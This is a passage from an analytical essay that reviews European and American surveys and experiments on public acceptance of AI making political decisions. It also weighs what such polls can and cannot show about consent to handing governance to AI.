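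Later surveys from the university are less favourable to AI, though none repeats the question about parliament. IE University's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections* reports that in 2024, 34% of Europeans under 35 said they would trust an AI app to vote for candidates on their behalf. Its *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that in ten countries in 2025, 90% preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. This question is about bosses rather than governments, but it is unusually useful because the AI is described as flawless, which sets aside the problem of selecting a good one.

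### Politicians, AI or both

Surveys like these mix opinions about AI with opinions about whoever is in office. An experiment can partly separate the two by comparing people's reactions to descriptions of different ways to make the same kind of decision. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports such an experiment with 572 people, in which decisions were made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, or by politicians and AI together.

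Participants judged three kinds of legitimacy: input (whether citizens' views count), throughput (whether the process is fair and open), and output (whether the results are good). They considered the existing arrangement without AI the most democratic on input. On throughput and output, they rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians alone. They tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate.

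So a government seems to lose little public approval when an AI advises it, but much more when an AI decides by itself. This may be because people want somebody they elected to have the last word, or simply because they dislike decisions that involve no human judgement. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Germany offered a more concrete case, where a pilot project was already using AI to suggest sites for wind turbines. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 German citizens to judge siting decisions made by people alone or by people with AI support. The human-only process scored slightly higher on input, with no detectable difference on process or results. Because people sometimes accept unusual measures in an emergency, the researchers also described the energy shortage to some participants as a security threat, but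 this did not measurably improve their view of decisions made with AI. The journal received the paper in January 2024, so the answers predate most of the recent growth in what AI can do.

Lünich and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. In 2021, 46% were willing to give it seats in parliament. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Using AI in political decisions could mean only asking it for advice, and Germans are unlikely to object more to an AI adviser than to an AI legislator.

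### American polls in 2026

The most direct evidence on whether people would accept rule by AI comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported the results on 28 November. Of those surveyed, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

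Another question in the poll described a blissful life in which AI did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions, and people lived like well-cared-for "pet dogs". Two-thirds rejected it, according to *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), part of a series in which the blogger interviews Claude about how it would govern. Koenfucius thinks people want to choose their own hardships, as mountain climbers do. That may be right, but some people probably rejected the scenario because the comparison with dogs is insulting.

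The 59% figure is a better guide. Koenfucius describes what appears to be the same question, and says it asked about a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. The question therefore made AI rule sound attractive, and most people still said no. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", not just AI gone wrong. That is reasonable if people accepted that the AI would stay benevolent, but many may not have. In a late September poll of 1,000 registered US voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

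The other 41% can't be counted as supporters of AI rule, since some may have been unsure. Asked about a world without work, 65% of the Blue Rose sample were opposed, 20% were in favour and 15% were unsure.

Bryson Gillette's poll comes closest to testing Lovely's prediction. In it, 58% of respondents opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. A respondent could oppose this because they expect to lose their job, without having any view on who should govern.

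Results of polls about stopping AI depend heavily on the choices offered. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The button gave no option to slow AI down, so people who would prefer slower progress may have chosen to press it.

Fear of AI is also a poor measure of whether people would consent to its rule. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Some of them might accept an AI they believed was safe. In an earlier survey, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity",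 but they had been asked to suppose that developers built it without proper safeguards. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill said of the Quinnipiac poll that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. That worry counts against human rulers who control powerful AI as well as against AI rulers.

### Support among AI researchers

There seems to be no survey of AI researchers about handover. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it and that support is higher inside AI companies. Williams repeats this estimate and also calls the idea mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has a lot of influence on AI safety research. These are their impressions, and the percentage depends on whom one counts, because the AI safety community has no membership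 list.

Even if somebody asked twenty randomly chosen members and seven supported handover, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. In practice, people hear mostly from colleagues and friends, who tend to agree with each other. Teslo quotes Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, as saying "We live in a bubble" about people in the field.

According to the Axios report that Lovely quotes, the common view at Anthropic is that people should give up some of their power to decide, but the report doesn't specify how much. That could mean letting AI approve visas, which about a third of Europeans would already have accepted in 2021, or giving it permanent control of the economy.

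*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 US voters and 120 machine-learning researchers on who should manage the risks of advanced AI. Researchers are hard to survey properly because they seldom respond. Of the 8,000 authors from leading machine-learning conferences who were emailed and offered $50 for ten minutes, only 1.5% agreed to take part. More than half of each group chose international bodies. Voters were warier of national governments than the researchers were, but they could choose international bodies instead. Distrust of one's own government is therefore weak evidence of support for AI rule when a question offers AI as the only alternative. This survey did not offer AI as a choice, so it can't show how many would have picked it.

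### Whether people could take control back

People might accept an AI government that they could vote out but reject the same government if it were permanent. None of these surveys tested this directly. The Blue Rose questions suggest lasting control but don't state it, and the parliamentary question leaves human members in place without specifying whether they could take the seats back. Starke and Lünich's participants objected most when AI decided alone, but the experiment varied who made the decision, not whether anyone could later remove the AI.

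A fairly cheap experiment could test whether people's consent to rule by AI depends on being able to dismiss it. Researchers could tell 1,600 people that an AI would run their country well and that voters could dismiss it every four years, and tell another 1,600 the same, except that nobody could ever dismiss it. Groups of that size would usually reveal a difference of five percentage points. Two more groups could be told that the AI's record was only average, which would show whether people care more about good results or about being able to dismiss the AI.

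If people were much more willing to accept AI in government when they could remove it, that would help explain how a person could support AI seats in parliament and still want humans to make all major decisions. If being able to remove it did not affect their views, many objections to permanent AI rule would be objections to AI in government generally, and promising regular elections would not win much support.

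### What an answer to a pollster is worth

Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that people have given it. If 68% of Americans want humans to make all major decisions, a company that handed those decisions to AI could not plausibly claim public approval. But a poll with 75% in favour would not authorise a handover, because respondents answer only for themselves and aren't asked to commit to anything. Most have also thought very little about the question. A long public debate and a referendum would be better evidence, though a permanent handover would still bind people who had no vote.

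People may also approve of something in general but refuse it in a particular case. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which 50% of Germans accepted onshore wind farms, but only 35% did if one stood within 500 metres of their home. Support for an AI housing official could fall once it started turning down applications. Support could also rise if people had used such a system for years and found it fair, since many people come to trust machines they once feared.

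Surveys are even weaker evidence of who would govern well. Participants in Starke and Lünich's experiment rated the results of EU decisions from descriptions alone. Europeans who supported having an algorithm in parliament in 2021 had no record of an algorithm legislating to judge by, and Americans who rejected superintelligent rule in 2026 had never lived under it. Hurricane models can be compared by their forecast errors, so there is no point in polling the public about which is best.

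Government differs from hurricane forecasting, though, because how good a government is depends partly on what people want. If two-thirds of a country would hate to live like well-kept pets, a ruler that gave them that life would be governing badly in at least one respect, even if they were healthy and well housed.
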